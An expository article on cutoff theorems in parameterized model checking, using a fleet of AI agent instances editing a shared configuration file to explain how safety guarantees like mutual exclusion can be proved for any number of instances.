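# Cutoff results and whether a safety guarantee for AI agents holds for any number of running instances

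## What it means for a guarantee to hold for any number of instances

In the verification of computer systems, a cutoff is a system size large enough that a result checked at every size up to it also holds at every larger size. Computer scientists developed cutoffs for locks, leader elections, cache protocols and other distributed software that has to work on however many machines its users connect. Software made of AI agents raises the same problem because an operator can run many copies of one agent and vary the number with demand.

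Suppose a company keeps its production configuration, the settings of its live service, in one shared file. Copies of an AI agent read incoming tickets and change the file accordingly. Each running copy is an *instance*, and the running instances together are the *fleet*. Conventional code called *orchestration software* starts instances when tickets pile up and stops some when the queue empties, so the fleet may have three instances at night and four hundred after a bad release. If two instances edit the file at the same moment, one can overwrite part of the other's change and leave settings that nobody chose. The company wants to rule that out at every fleet size, including sizes it never tested.

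Roughly 950 agents running Anthropic's model Claude worked on a search that found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, according to The News International's *Anthropic reveals how Claude AI helped discover novel CRISPR-like enzyme* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' direction as high-level only. In business use, thousands of requests can arrive at once, each needing its own isolated session, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Scaling Agent Workloads at Vercel* (2026). The set of running agents can also change during the work. In Intent, an open-source system for running many agents, a long-running agent can share what it knows with a fresh agent and then retire to avoid having to compress its working memory (Wroblewski, *Crazy Agent Scale*, 2026).

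### From one agent to a model of the fleet

Any proof about such a fleet requires a mathematical description of a single agent. The simplest kind lists the *states* the agent can be in and the *transitions* between them. The configuration agent needs only three states: idle, waiting to edit, and editing. An idle instance may start waiting at any time, and an editing instance may go idle at any time. A waiting instance may start editing only if no other instance is editing. Researchers call such a condition a *guard*.

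This description is the *agent template*, and every instance is a copy of it. Emerson and Kahlon used the same template, with different state names, to illustrate their work on guarded systems in 2000, and *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness* (Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov, 2015) uses it again. A real agent does far more than wait and edit, but the template keeps only what matters for coordination.

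The *environment* is whatever all the instances share, such as a lock, a database or a controller. S(n) denotes the environment together with n instances. A joint state of S(n) consists of the state of the environment and the state of each instance. A run is a sequence of joint states in which each follows from the one before by an allowed transition. The family S(1), S(2), S(3) and so on is a *parameterized system*.

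*Model checking* automatically searches all the joint states that a system can reach to find out whether a property holds. Unlike a test, which follows one order in which the instances move, it covers every possible order. If the property fails, a model checker can usually produce a run that shows how.

Properties come in two main kinds. A *safety property* rules out something bad, and every violation shows up after finitely many steps. *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham, 2024) defines it as a set of permitted states, and a system satisfies the property if every state it can reach is in that set. A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually, for instance that every waiting instance gets to edit. No finite run can refute a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later. Liveness also requires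 an assumption about scheduling because, as Außerlechner and colleagues point out for this template, an instance that never gets a turn will wait forever, however well the lock works.

Since the fleet has no fixed size, the property has to quantify over instances instead of naming them. The company's requirement becomes:

for all i ≠ j, at every moment: not (i is editing and j is editing).

Jacobs and Sakr (2017), in *Analyzing Guarded Protocols*, use a slightly richer version for shared data, in which no process may write while another is reading or writing. The same formula applies to any number of instances. With 950 instances it covers 450,775 pairs, but the instances are copies of each other, so any pair can do whatever any other pair can, and watching instances 1 and 2 is enough.

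### Why checking one size after another fails

Even when we watch only two instances, the model must include the other 948, because they can hold the lock and block those two. If a template has 10 states, n instances have 10ⁿ joint states: 100,000 for five instances, ten billion for ten, and 10⁹⁵⁰ for a fleet of 950 like Anthropic's. The environment's states multiply this number further. Verification researchers call this problem state explosion.

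Model checkers can reduce the number of joint states they have to check. If the instances are interchangeable, it is enough to record how many are in each state, not which ones. For ten instances of a 10-state template, this reduces ten billion joint states to 92,378, but for 950 instances it still leaves about 1.8 × 10²¹. Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards*, ran off-the-shelf model checkers on seven coordination protocols, with templates of between 5 and 26 states. Checking time grew roughly exponentially with the number of processes, and beyond nine processes all seven protocols exceeded the 30-minute limit. Faster hardware would help only a little. In a plain enumeration of a 10-state template, a computer ten times as fast could handle one more instance in the same time.

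Even unlimited hardware would not be enough, because any finite list of checked sizes leaves all the larger ones unchecked. The company wants to solve the *parameterized model checking problem*, which means determining whether S(n) satisfies the property for every n. *Parameterized Model-checking of Discrete-Timed Networks and Symmetric-Broadcast Systems* (Aminof, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with traditional model checking, which works with a fixed number of participants.

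A design that works for ten instances may not work for a thousand. Jaber and colleagues describe a template with two loops, one of three states and one of five. One instance goes round the short loop while the others go round the long one, all in step. Each signal moves the instances forward one state, and the instance that sent it drops out for good. A certain target state becomes reachable only when the instances in both loops are in the right states at the same time. Because getting there uses up senders, it takes at least 16 instances. If the target is the forbidden state, the system passes at every size from 1 to 15 and fails at 16. In similar templates whose loops have p and q states, where p and q have no common factor, the first failure comes at p × q + 1 instances. With loops of 19 and 50 states, that would be 951 instances, one more than the enzyme search used.

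Leaving the number of instances open can also make the problem easier. Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, mention liveness checking for a class of shared-memory programs. The problem is PSPACE-complete for a given number of processes, but when the number is a parameter it is in NP, which most computer scientists believe is an easier class. This is because the search for a bad run can add as many processes as the run needs. For some other ways of communicating, no algorithm can solve the parameterized problem.

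### Two definitions of a cutoff

A cutoff replaces infinitely many checks with finitely many. For a given system and property, c is a *cutoff* if the following two statements are equivalent:

- S(n) satisfies the property for all n up to c;
- S(n) satisfies the property for all n.

Lotan and colleagues use this definition, and Außerlechner and colleagues trace it to Emerson and Kahlon. Jacobs and Sakr cite a cutoff of k + 1 for properties that refer to k instances in systems with guards of this kind, provided the system cannot deadlock. Mutual exclusion refers to two instances, so the cutoff for the configuration fleet is three. Fleets of one, two and three copies of the three-state template have at most 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 joint states in total, and checking those is enough to determine whether mutual exclusion holds for four hundred instances.

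Many papers use "cutoff" in a stricter sense. We can call c a *stable cutoff* if, for every n ≥ c, S(n) satisfies the property exactly when S(c) does. Außerlechner and colleagues define cutoffs this way, as does *Reactive Synthesis* (2018), which gives the example of a cutoff of 2, where checking S(2) is enough to determine whether the property holds for each n ≥ 2. Every stable cutoff is also a cutoff in the weaker sense, because if every system up to size c satisfies the property, then S(c) does, and so does every larger system.

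The reverse is false. Suppose each configuration change needs approval from two instances other than the one that wrote it, and the property is that the fleet can get a change approved. The property fails for one or two instances and holds for three or more. By the weaker definition 1 is a cutoff, because S(1) fails and so "for all n" is false. That is correct but doesn't help a company that never runs fewer than ten instances. The company needs the smallest stable cutoff, which is 3. Außerlechner and colleagues give essentially this reason for preferring the stricter definition. Horn and Sangnier also note that a plain "for all n" doesn't account for properties that need a minimum number of participants. They define a cut-off as a number from which the desired behaviour is possible at every larger size.

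### Do cutoffs always exist?

Papers seem to disagree about whether cutoffs exist, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they define a cutoff and whether their claims concern one system or a whole class of systems. Jaber and colleagues write that a cutoff exists for any given parameterized system and any safety property, whereas Horn and Sangnier write that many parameterized systems have none, even for basic properties.

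Under the weaker definition, every system has a cutoff. If the guarantee fails at some size, the smallest such size is a cutoff, and if it never fails, 1 is a cutoff. This proof doesn't give the cutoff's value, because knowing which case applies requires solving the parameterized problem. An algorithm that computed a cutoff for every system in a class of finite-state systems would also let us solve the parameterized problem for that class, by checking the finitely many sizes up to each cutoff. So if no algorithm solves the problem for such a class, no algorithm computes the cutoffs either, even though they exist.

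Even a single system may have no stable cutoff. Suppose the instances vote on each change, every instance votes yes or no exactly once, and the property is that a completed vote never ends in a tie. A tie is possible only with an even number of instances, so the property fails for every even number and holds for every odd one. S(c) and S(c + 1) therefore give different results for every c, and there is no stable cutoff, although 2 is a cutoff in the weaker sense.

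This problem cannot arise when extra instances can sit idle without affecting the others. Any bad run of ten instances is then also a bad run of eleven, with the eleventh doing nothing. So if any sizes fail, they are all the sizes from some k upwards, and k is a cutoff under both definitions. The configuration template has this property because an idle instance never blocks another, but the voting fleet lacks it because every instance has to vote.

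When researchers say that cutoffs do not exist, they often mean that no single number works for a whole class of systems and properties. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) defines a class as having no cutoff if, for every c, some system in it passes at all sizes up to c and fails at a larger one. For example, if the configuration service has room for 100 waiting requests, and each instance can have one request waiting, the queue can overflow only when there are at least 101 instances. A queue with room for q requests therefore has a cutoff of q + 1. Because q can be any number, no single cutoff works for all such systems, even though each has its own.

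For this reason, a useful cutoff theorem usually gives a formula for the cutoff, based on quantities such as the number of states in the template or the number of instances the property refers to. The cutoff also has to be small enough to check. Jaber and colleagues warn that for systems in which one process can signal all the others at once, general cutoffs grow with the size of the template faster than any primitive recursive function, and therefore faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

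### Three meanings of "any number"

An operator who asks for a guarantee at any number of instances could have three different things in mind.

The definitions of S(n) and of a cutoff allow n to be any number but assume that it stays the same throughout a run. In Horn and Sangnier's model, n stays fixed because no step creates or removes a process. A proof for every fixed n covers both a run with 40 instances and a separate run with 400.

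A guarantee that holds for S(n), the system with a fixed number n of instances, does not cover a fleet that grows from 40 to 400 instances or shrinks back while running, even if it holds for every n. If the orchestration software stops an instance in the middle of an edit and only that instance can release the lock, no instance can edit again. If the software frees the lock before the stopped instance's last write reaches the file, two edits can overlap. Neither event occurs in any S(n), so checking S(n) will not find these failures for any n. Verification can also be easier when the number of instances changes. Aminof, Rubin and colleagues describe a result by Bertrand and Fournier on networks of agents with clocks and random choices. In some settings, the verification problem is undecidable when the number of agents is fixed but unknown, and decidable when agents join and leave with given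 probabilities.

Finally, the operator may settle for a bound on the chance of failure. Suppose each instance has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of ignoring the lock, independently of the others. The chance that at least one instance ignores it on a given day is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 percent for 10 instances and about 61 percent for 950. If the company sets its limit at 5 percent, a fleet of up to 51 instances stays within the limit and any larger fleet exceeds it. The property therefore has a stable cutoff at 52, but the guarantee does not hold for every number of instances.

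## How a cutoff is proved

Most cutoff proofs use induction on the size of the fleet. They show that if a fleet with more than c instances can violate the property, then so can a smaller fleet. Repeating this step eventually gives a fleet of at most c instances that can violate the property, so c is a cutoff. The hard part is proving that a smaller fleet with a violation always exists.

### Deleting one instance from a fleet with a lock

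Suppose the orchestration software protects the configuration file with a lock, which is either free or held. The template still has the states idle, waiting and editing, but its steps now involve the lock:

- from idle to waiting, at any time;
- from waiting to editing, if the lock is free, which also sets the lock to held;
- from editing to idle, at any time, which also sets the lock to free.

At the start every instance is idle and the lock is free. A violation is a state in which two instances are editing.

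The proof takes a violating run with three or more instances and stops it at the first moment when two of them, A and B, are editing. It then removes any other instance, D, along with all of D's steps, and has the remaining instances repeat their own steps in the same order. If they can do so, the new run still ends with A and B editing, with one instance fewer.

Starting to wait and finishing an edit don't depend on the lock, so those steps always work. Only taking the lock could fail, because the lock has to be free. The proof therefore just needs to show that whenever the lock is free in the original run, it is also free in the shortened run.

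This is true at the start, and the steps of the remaining instances change the lock in the same way in both runs. When D takes the lock, the original lock becomes held, so there is nothing to show. This could fail only when D releases the lock, which frees it in the original run and does nothing in the shortened one. If the lock in the shortened run were held at that moment, one of the remaining instances would have taken it and not finished editing. But D was also editing until it released the lock, so two instances would have been editing at once before the run ended. This is impossible because the run stops as soon as two instances are editing at once.

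So if a violation can occur with n instances, where n is at least 3, one can also occur with n − 1. The argument stops at two instances, because deleting A or B would remove the violation, so the cutoff is 2. S(2) has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 joint states, of which the fleet can reach eight: four with the lock free and nobody editing, and four with the lock held and exactly one instance editing. None of these eight states has two instances editing at once, so no larger fleet can have two editing at once either.

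The general theorem in the previous section gave a cutoff of 3 for the version without a lock variable. A proof for a single template may give a smaller cutoff because it can use that template's details, while the theorem has to cover every template with guards of a certain kind.

The deletion argument does not assume that the lock works. Suppose a programmer splits the second step in two, so that an instance first sees that the lock is free and only later sets it to held and starts editing. The argument still holds and the cutoff is still 2, but checking S(2) now finds a failure in which both instances see a free lock and start editing.

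### When instances react to a busy lock

Suppose that, to avoid delays, the company changes the rule for when a waiting instance finds the lock held. The instance now writes its change to a shared backup file and then goes idle. The backup file has no lock of its own. Can two instances write to it at once?

When only one or two instances are running, no two can write to the backup at the same time. An instance starts writing to the backup only while another instance holds the lock, so if A is already writing there, B can start only if a third instance holds the lock. With three instances, D can take the lock, and A and B can both find it held and write to the backup. The property holds at sizes 1 and 2 and fails at every size from 3 up, so 2 is not a cutoff.

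Deletion fails here because it removes D, which isn't one of the two instances writing to the backup. Without D, the lock is free when A checks it, so A can't take the step it took in the original run. In the first template, a free lock could only help the other instances. Now some steps need a free lock and others need a held one, so the lock's state in the smaller fleet has to match the original exactly.

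The solution is to keep a third instance as a stand-in for all the others, since in a large fleet different lock holders may have diverted A and B at different times. Whenever any instance other than A and B takes the lock, the stand-in goes from idle to waiting to editing, and when that instance releases the lock, so does the stand-in. One stand-in is enough because only one instance can hold the lock at a time, which a short proof below establishes. After each copied step, the lock is in the same state in the three-instance run as in the original run, so A and B can repeat everything they did. The violation can therefore also occur with three instances, which makes the cutoff 3.

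In general, the smaller system has to keep the instances that the property is about, plus enough others to allow every step those instances took. The number of others needed depends largely on how instances communicate.

### Having a solver check the argument

It is easy to overlook a case in an argument like this. Lotan and colleagues developed a way to have a computer check it, based on what they call a *size-reducing simulation*. This is a matching between larger and smaller states of the system that meets four conditions for some number k:

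- The smaller state always has fewer elements (here, instances).
- Every starting state with more than k elements matches some smaller starting state.
- Whenever the larger system takes a step, the smaller one can take zero or more steps so that the two match again.
- If the larger state violates the property, so does the smaller one.

If such a matching exists, k is a cutoff. In the first lock example, two states match if the remaining instances are doing the same things in both and the smaller system's lock is free whenever the larger one's is. When D moves, the smaller system takes no steps.

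Lotan and colleagues write these conditions in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" or "some" elements and the relations between them. They then use Z3, an SMT solver (a program that searches for a situation in which a formula is true), to look for a counterexample to each condition. If none can exist, the condition holds.

First-order logic can't compare the sizes of two arbitrary sets, so in this method the smaller system is always the larger one with a single element deleted. It also can't directly express "there is a smaller state such that", because a state is a collection of relations and not a single element, so the user writes formulas that compute the smaller state from the larger one. The solver checks that these formulas turn starting states into starting states, steps into steps and violations into violations. It also checks that deleting the element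 leaves a legitimate state, and that an element that can be deleted at the start can still be deleted later. This version is stricter, because the smaller system has to match each of the larger system's steps with one step or none. The stand-in above needs two steps to take the lock, so that argument would need reworking.

The main example is a protocol for detecting when a computation spread over a tree of nodes has finished. A node terminates once all its children have sent it an acknowledgement, and then sends one to its own parent. The safety property is that if the root has terminated, every node has. This holds in a finite tree because a chain of parents and children connects every node to the root, and each parent terminates only after its children have.

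The property can fail in an infinite tree. For example, the root could be at 0 and the other nodes at 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with each node below all those closer to 0. Every other node is a descendant of the root, but none is its child, because there is always another node in between. The root has no children to wait for, so it can terminate immediately while all the others are still running. First-order logic can't express that a tree is finite, so the protocol's first-order description also allows this infinite tree, and the property can't be proved from that description alone.

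Deletion avoids the problem because it is an induction on size, which works only for finite trees. If the root has terminated and some node X has not, we can delete any other node, connect its children to its parent, and redirect the acknowledgements to bypass it. When the deleted node terminates in the larger tree, nothing happens in the smaller one. The smaller tree therefore has the same violation, and we can repeat the deletion until only the root and X remain, so the cutoff is 2.

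Lotan and colleagues proved cutoffs for eight examples, and every run took less than ten seconds on a laptop. Some of the examples have several kinds of element, and for these the method finds a cutoff for one kind at a time.

| Example | What it does | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| TreeTermination | Detects that every node in a tree has finished | 2 nodes |
| EchoMachine | Repeats one value over many rounds | 3 rounds, 2 values |
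| ToyConsensus | Lets groups of nodes choose a single value | 2 values, 2 quorums, 4 nodes |
| LockServer | Gives a lock to one node at a time | 2 nodes |
| ListToken | Passes a token along a linked list | 3 nodes |
| PlusMinus | Threads raise and then lower a counter that must not go negative | 1 thread |
| EqualSum | Threads add up the same array and must get the same sum | 2 threads, 2 array positions |
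| EqualSumOrders | The same, but each thread reads the array in its own order | 2 threads, 4 array positions |

The user has to supply a description of the system, the property, a proposed cutoff and the formulas for the smaller state. Often the user must also add facts about the system, or hints about which step of the smaller system copies which step of the larger one. The tool has defaults for much of this. The default rule for which element to delete was good enough in all eight examples, and the user had to write an update for only one of three relations in the tree example. When a condition fails, Z3 usually gives a counterexample that can help the user repair the formulas.

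The method didn't make the proof for LockServer easier, because the extra facts that Lotan and colleagues needed were already enough to prove mutual exclusion directly. They also report that deletion can fail when a step depends on a global variable that the deleted element changed, as happened with the backup file.

### Finding the smaller system automatically

Bhat and Nagar (2022), in *Automating and Mechanizing Cutoff-based Verification of Distributed Protocols*, match every larger system directly with one small system of fixed size. Their three conditions are close to the last three above: starting states match starting states, the small system can match every step of the larger one, and a violation in the larger system implies one in the small system. When they check the steps, they may assume that no violation has happened yet, as the lock proof did by stopping at the first violation.

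Their tool also tries to build the small system itself, by working backwards from a violation. One of their examples is a database that spreads its entries over many nodes and moves them between nodes by message. The network can lose messages, so nodes resend them until they are acknowledged. Two nodes must never own the same key. The tool starts with two nodes that own the same key, finds the actions that could have led to this, then the actions that could have made those possible, and so on until it finds nothing new. Only four of the protocol's eight actions can help bring about a violation, and losing a message is not one of them. The tool then maps one of the two offending nodes to one node of the small system and all other nodes to a second one, which gives a cutoff of 2.

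Bhat and Nagar proved cutoffs for seven protocols this way, six of them equal to 2, and each proof took between 20 and 40 milliseconds. The tool found the right small system without help for four protocols, and the other three needed manual changes.

One of those three was two-phase commit, in which nodes vote on whether to carry out a transaction. If all vote yes, they commit, and if any node votes no or fails, they abort. A violation occurs if one node commits and another aborts. A two-node system can't reproduce everything a larger one does, because each of its nodes may have to represent many others. If one of those fails, its representative fails too and can no longer vote yes for the rest. Bhat and Nagar added a third node to take over all the failures, much like the stand-in that holds the lock, and the cutoff became 3. For a distributed lock service, they also had to change the protocol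 slightly in the small system so that it accepts out-of-date messages. The published version, *Automating Cutoff-based Verification of Distributed Protocols* (Bhat and Nagar, 2023), reports fully automatic proofs for eight protocols, including consensus protocols that rely on quorums.

Proofs that use a fixed small system have limits that proofs that delete one element at a time don't. Lotan and colleagues point out that Bhat and Nagar's method doesn't work for the tree protocol, because it doesn't use the fact that the tree is finite. They also argue that a fixed assignment of threads to representatives would fail for PlusMinus, where threads move between places in the program.

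Another approach is to try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until one works. *Cut-Offs in Parameterized Verification* (Abdulla, Holík and Haziza) describes a method that collects all the *views* of size k, which are what can be seen by looking at only k processes at a time. It then considers all systems, of any size, in which every group of k processes matches one of these views. If none of these systems violates the property, the property holds at every size. In parallel, the method searches the real system of size k for bugs.

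In the lock example, one of the views for k = 1 is "the lock is held and this instance is editing". Two instances editing at once would each fit that view, so k = 1 can't rule them out. With k = 2, no view contains two editing instances, so a fleet of any size can have at most one. Abdulla and colleagues found that k = 2 was also enough for a well-known mutual exclusion protocol by Burns. To compute the views of size k, they only need to look at systems with k + 1 processes.

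*DissProve* (Fontenot, Kaki and Chang, 2026) uses much of the same reasoning without computing a cutoff. The tool starts from a violation and works backwards, adding a process to the model only when an earlier event requires one. In one leader election, a bug let a node declare itself leader with half the votes instead of more than half. The tool starts with two nodes that disagree about the leader, traces the events that led to the disagreement, and adds a voter when it has to explain a vote. It assumes nothing about the other nodes, and there can be any number of them. The tool proved the corrected election and two-phase commit safe for any number of nodes. It only handles protocols in which each process sends at most one message of each type to each receiver, though a single round of many protocols can be described that way.

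Cutoffs are also useful beyond processes. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) applies a cutoff theorem to a restricted class of programs that convert one structured model into another. The theorem implies that if a solver verifies a program in this class for all inputs within a certain bound, the result holds for all inputs.

### Induction over time instead of size

The most common way to prove a safety property for any number of instances is to find an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies the safety property. This method doesn't use a cutoff. The induction is over the steps of a run, which can have any number of instances.

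Mutual exclusion itself is not inductive. Consider a state in which the lock is free but one instance is editing. Only one instance is editing, so mutual exclusion holds, but a waiting instance can now take the lock and break it. The fleet can never reach that state, but the proof has to rule it out explicitly. A stronger condition does so:

either the lock is free and nobody is editing, or the lock is held and exactly one instance is editing.

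This holds at the start. Taking the lock moves the fleet from the first case to the second, releasing it moves the fleet back, and no other step changes the lock or the number of editors. This proves mutual exclusion for any number of instances. The proof still works with the backup file, and for this lock it is simpler than the cutoff argument.

For other protocols the right condition is much harder to find. Ang, Pîrlea and Mathur (2026), in *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols*, give the example of a leader election on a ring. Each node sends its identification number to the next node. Nodes pass on numbers larger than their own and discard smaller ones, and a node that gets its own number back becomes leader. The proof that there is at most one leader needs the condition that a number in transit is larger than the numbers of all the nodes it has already passed. Two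 more obvious conditions, that a leader has the largest number and that any node that receives its own number has the largest, still allow a state in which a smaller number is about to arrive back at its owner. Ang and colleagues note that this counterexample alone gives little guidance towards the missing condition. They propose that designers instead describe a set of typical runs, prove that every run is equivalent to one of these up to reordering, and then prove safety for the typical runs only.

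Bhat and Nagar's cutoff proof for ring election needed two nodes and a matching with only two clauses. The matching is a kind of inductive invariant, because it has to hold at the start and after every step, but it relates two systems and doesn't have to include the reasons the protocol is safe. This doesn't always make it shorter; their matching for two-phase commit had 21 clauses.

Language models have made invariants much easier to find. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant for two-phase commit, but it ran out of time after 44 attempts. They then combined the model with IC3, an algorithm that finds one problematic state at a time, and asked the model only for conditions that would exclude the states found so far. Model-checking software tested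 every suggestion, so a wrong one could do no harm. In 171 seconds and with two calls to the model, this method produced eight conditions to add to the safety property.

The combined system found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test. The best of four earlier tools solved 26, and the model on its own solved 23. The hardest was a protocol from the database MongoDB for changing which servers belong to a group. The combined system took about 75 minutes to solve it, and none of the earlier tools could.

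The system searches for invariants only on small instances of each protocol, and without a cutoff, a condition that is inductive at those sizes might not be inductive at larger ones. Cao and colleagues therefore used the proof checker TLAPS to prove all 29 invariants for instances of any size. Language-model agents also did most of this work, including a proof of more than 3,000 lines for the MongoDB protocol. Bhat and Nagar turned to cutoffs largely because invariants were so hard to find, which is now a weaker reason to use them.

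### Counting instances instead of tracking them

Another alternative, *counter abstraction*, builds on the previous section's shortcut of recording only how many instances are in each state. A state of the lock fleet then consists of the lock's state and the numbers of idle, waiting and editing instances. When an instance takes the lock, the number waiting goes down by one and the number editing goes up by one. Any state with two or more instances editing is a violation.

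Since the fleet can have any size, the numbers have no upper limit and there are infinitely many states. One remedy is to record each number only as 0, 1 or "2 or more". The lock fleet then has at most 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 states, which cover every fleet size. If "2 or more" instances are waiting and one leaves, there may be one left or still "2 or more", so the model has to allow both. It therefore includes everything the real fleet can do, and some things it can't. This doesn't affect the result for the lock, because the number editing never gets above 1. But four and five instances both count as "2 or more", so in the voting example from the previous section the model would produce warnings of ties even for fleets of odd size.

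The other remedy is to keep exact counts and treat the total n as an unknown. This suits algorithms whose steps depend on n, such as those that wait for a majority. Deletion is awkward for these algorithms because removing one instance also changes how many votes make a majority.

*Threshold automata* are a standard model for such algorithms. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026) gives the example of a simple agreement algorithm with n processes, of which at most t are faulty, where n is more than 3t. Every process sends a 0 or a 1, and accepts a value if it receives at least n − t votes for it. Faulty processes can send anything, so the model leaves them out and lowers the threshold to account for their votes. If f processes are actually faulty, n − t − f honest votes may be enough. A state records the number of honest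 processes at each point in the algorithm, the numbers of votes, and the values of n, t and f.

Larger algorithms often use smaller ones like this, and their models quickly become too large to check. Eichler and Jacobs check each smaller algorithm separately, then replace it with a single step that all processes take together. No algorithm can solve every verification problem in the resulting model, but their procedure gives a definite answer if the number of these joint steps in a run has a known limit. They expect such a limit in many practical uses.

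Many algorithms also run for an unlimited number of rounds, and fast processes can be many rounds ahead of slow ones, so counting the processes in each round separately would require an unlimited number of counters. Bertrand, Ghorpade and Rubin (2026), in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems*, show how to use a fixed number of counters instead, without losing or adding any violations of the properties they consider. With the model checker nuXmv, they verified three consensus algorithms and the leader election of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, for every permitted number of processes. They proved both safety and liveness properties, including that the consensus algorithms eventually reach a decision under certain conditions. The general problem remains undecidable, so nuXmv might never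 reach an answer for some other algorithm.

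## How the way agents communicate decides whether a usable cutoff exists

The number of stand-ins a cutoff proof needs depends on what instances can find out about each other. One stand-in was enough when instances could notice only that some instance held the lock. If instances can send each other a single bit of their own choosing, there may be no way to compute how many stand-ins the proof needs.

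### Passing a token round a ring

Suppose the configuration fleet uses a lease instead of a lock. The instances have a fixed circular order, and only the one that holds the lease may edit the file. When it finishes, it passes the lease to the next instance. Researchers call the lease a *token* and the arrangement a *token ring*. The token carries no data, and passing it is the only way the instances communicate.

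Emerson and Namjoshi proved in 1995 that small rings are enough to settle what happens in all larger ones. Jacobs and Bloem (2014), in *Parameterized Synthesis*, list the cutoffs, which depend on the form of the property:

- 2 for a property of each single instance, such as "every request for the lease eventually succeeds";
- 3 for a property of an instance and its successor in the ring;
- 4 for a property of any two instances, such as mutual exclusion;
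- 5 for a property of an instance, its successor and any third instance.

Each of these numbers is the number of instances the property mentions plus the number of unbroken stretches of instances it doesn't mention. A single stand-in can replace each stretch, because an instance can observe only that the token left and later came back, not how many other instances it went through. If the property is about one instance, there is one stretch, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. Two instances anywhere in the ring can have a stretch on either side, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. If they are neighbours, only one stretch remains, and three instances are enough. For properties of any k instances, Aminof and colleagues give a cutoff of 2k. If any instance may pass the token to any other, one stand-in can replace all the unmentioned instances, and the cutoff falls to k + 1.

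The theorem assumes that every holder eventually passes the token on. It also excludes properties that refer to "the next step", because counting steps could reveal the size of the ring.

The 2k rule can fail for properties that mix "all" and "some". For example, the statement "there are two instances such that every instance is one of them or next to one of them" mentions three instances, so the rule gives a cutoff of 6. The statement holds in a ring of six but fails in a ring of seven, because two instances and their neighbours make at most six. Aminof and colleagues used a formula of this kind to correct an earlier paper that had applied the rule too widely.

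### What one bit on the token changes

Suzuki proved in 1988 that if the token can have two values and its holder chooses which one to send, no algorithm can determine, for every template, whether a safety property holds in rings of all sizes.

According to *Two three pages papers* (2012), Apt and Kozen had already proved a more general result in 1986. *Parameterized Verification of Disjunctive Timed Networks* (André, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) reports that Apt and Kozen showed the verification problem is undecidable for systems made of any number of finite-state parts, and that Suzuki showed it remains undecidable even if the parts are identical and can barely communicate.

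The general result is easy to believe if S(n) can be a different program for each n. For any computer program, S(n) could run that program for n steps. Each S(n) is finite, but "the program has not halted" holds for every n only if the program runs forever, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. Suzuki's result is more worrying for a fleet because it applies even when all instances are copies of one small template, as they are in a fleet.

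In such a fleet, the instances can serve as a computer's memory. The proof can use a *two-counter machine*, which has a finite program and two counters that hold whole numbers of any size. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or test whether it is zero. These operations are enough to compute anything an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will halt.

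To run the machine on a ring, let the instance that starts with the token be the controller, which follows the program. Every other instance stores one bit for each counter, and the value of a counter is the number of instances whose bit for it is 1. A ring of n instances can therefore count up to n − 1. Aminof and colleagues use this layout for rings in which instances can send the token either way. In a one-way ring with a one-bit token, the controller can work in cycles of four rounds. During the first three rounds, the token's value spells out one of the six possible commands. In the fourth round, the controller sends a 0 and the other instances carry out the command:

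- To add one, the first instance whose bit for that counter is 0 changes it to 1, and changes the token to 1 so that nobody else adds anything.
- To subtract one, the first instance whose bit is 1 changes it to 0 and changes the token to 1.
- To test for zero, any instance whose bit is 1 changes the token to 1.

A token that comes back to the controller as 0 after a test means that the counter is zero. After an addition, it means the ring has run out of memory, and the controller stops for good. Each instance needs to remember only its two bits, the command, and the number of the round, so the template is the same for every ring size.

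If the machine halts, its counters never exceed some number, and any ring large enough to hold that number reaches the halting state. If it doesn't halt, no ring reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide "the controller never reaches the halting state" for all ring sizes would solve the halting problem, so no computable formula gives a cutoff for all such templates.

Other proofs use instances as memory in different ways. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Distributed Algorithms* (2015) uses the ring as the tape of a Turing machine. Each instance stores the symbol in one cell and whether the machine's head is there. For the round-based algorithms that Bertrand and colleagues studied, the counters are the numbers of processes at certain points in the algorithm. Verification of these algorithms is decidable for any fixed number of processes, but not for all numbers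 at once.

In code, the difference between a ring with small cutoffs and one with no computable cutoff may be a single field. A bare lease corresponds to Emerson and Namjoshi's token. A lease with a status field that the holder fills in corresponds to Suzuki's token, which carries one bit, and a free-text note carries far more. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) describes how a signal that all instances can see has the same effect as a bit in the token, if the model assumes that the signal always matches what the token's sender intended.

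A token can carry data in some ways without losing the cutoffs. Aminof and colleagues allow a value if an instance holding the token can always go on to send any of the possible values and to receive any of them, so no instance can use the value to pass on a message. They also cite a result by Emerson and Kahlon for tokens whose message can change only a limited number of times. That result covers properties of one or two instances, and its cutoffs grow with the size of the template.

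Undecidability means that no method can succeed for every fleet with a status field. Someone may still prove a particular fleet safe by finding an inductive invariant for it.

### Guards on what the others are doing

The lock in the configuration fleet is a guard that requires all other instances to be outside the editing state. Jacobs and Sakr call such guards conjunctive, and their cutoff of k + 1 from the first section applies here. Removing an instance can never block a step with a conjunctive guard, because there is one fewer instance that could be in a state the guard forbids.

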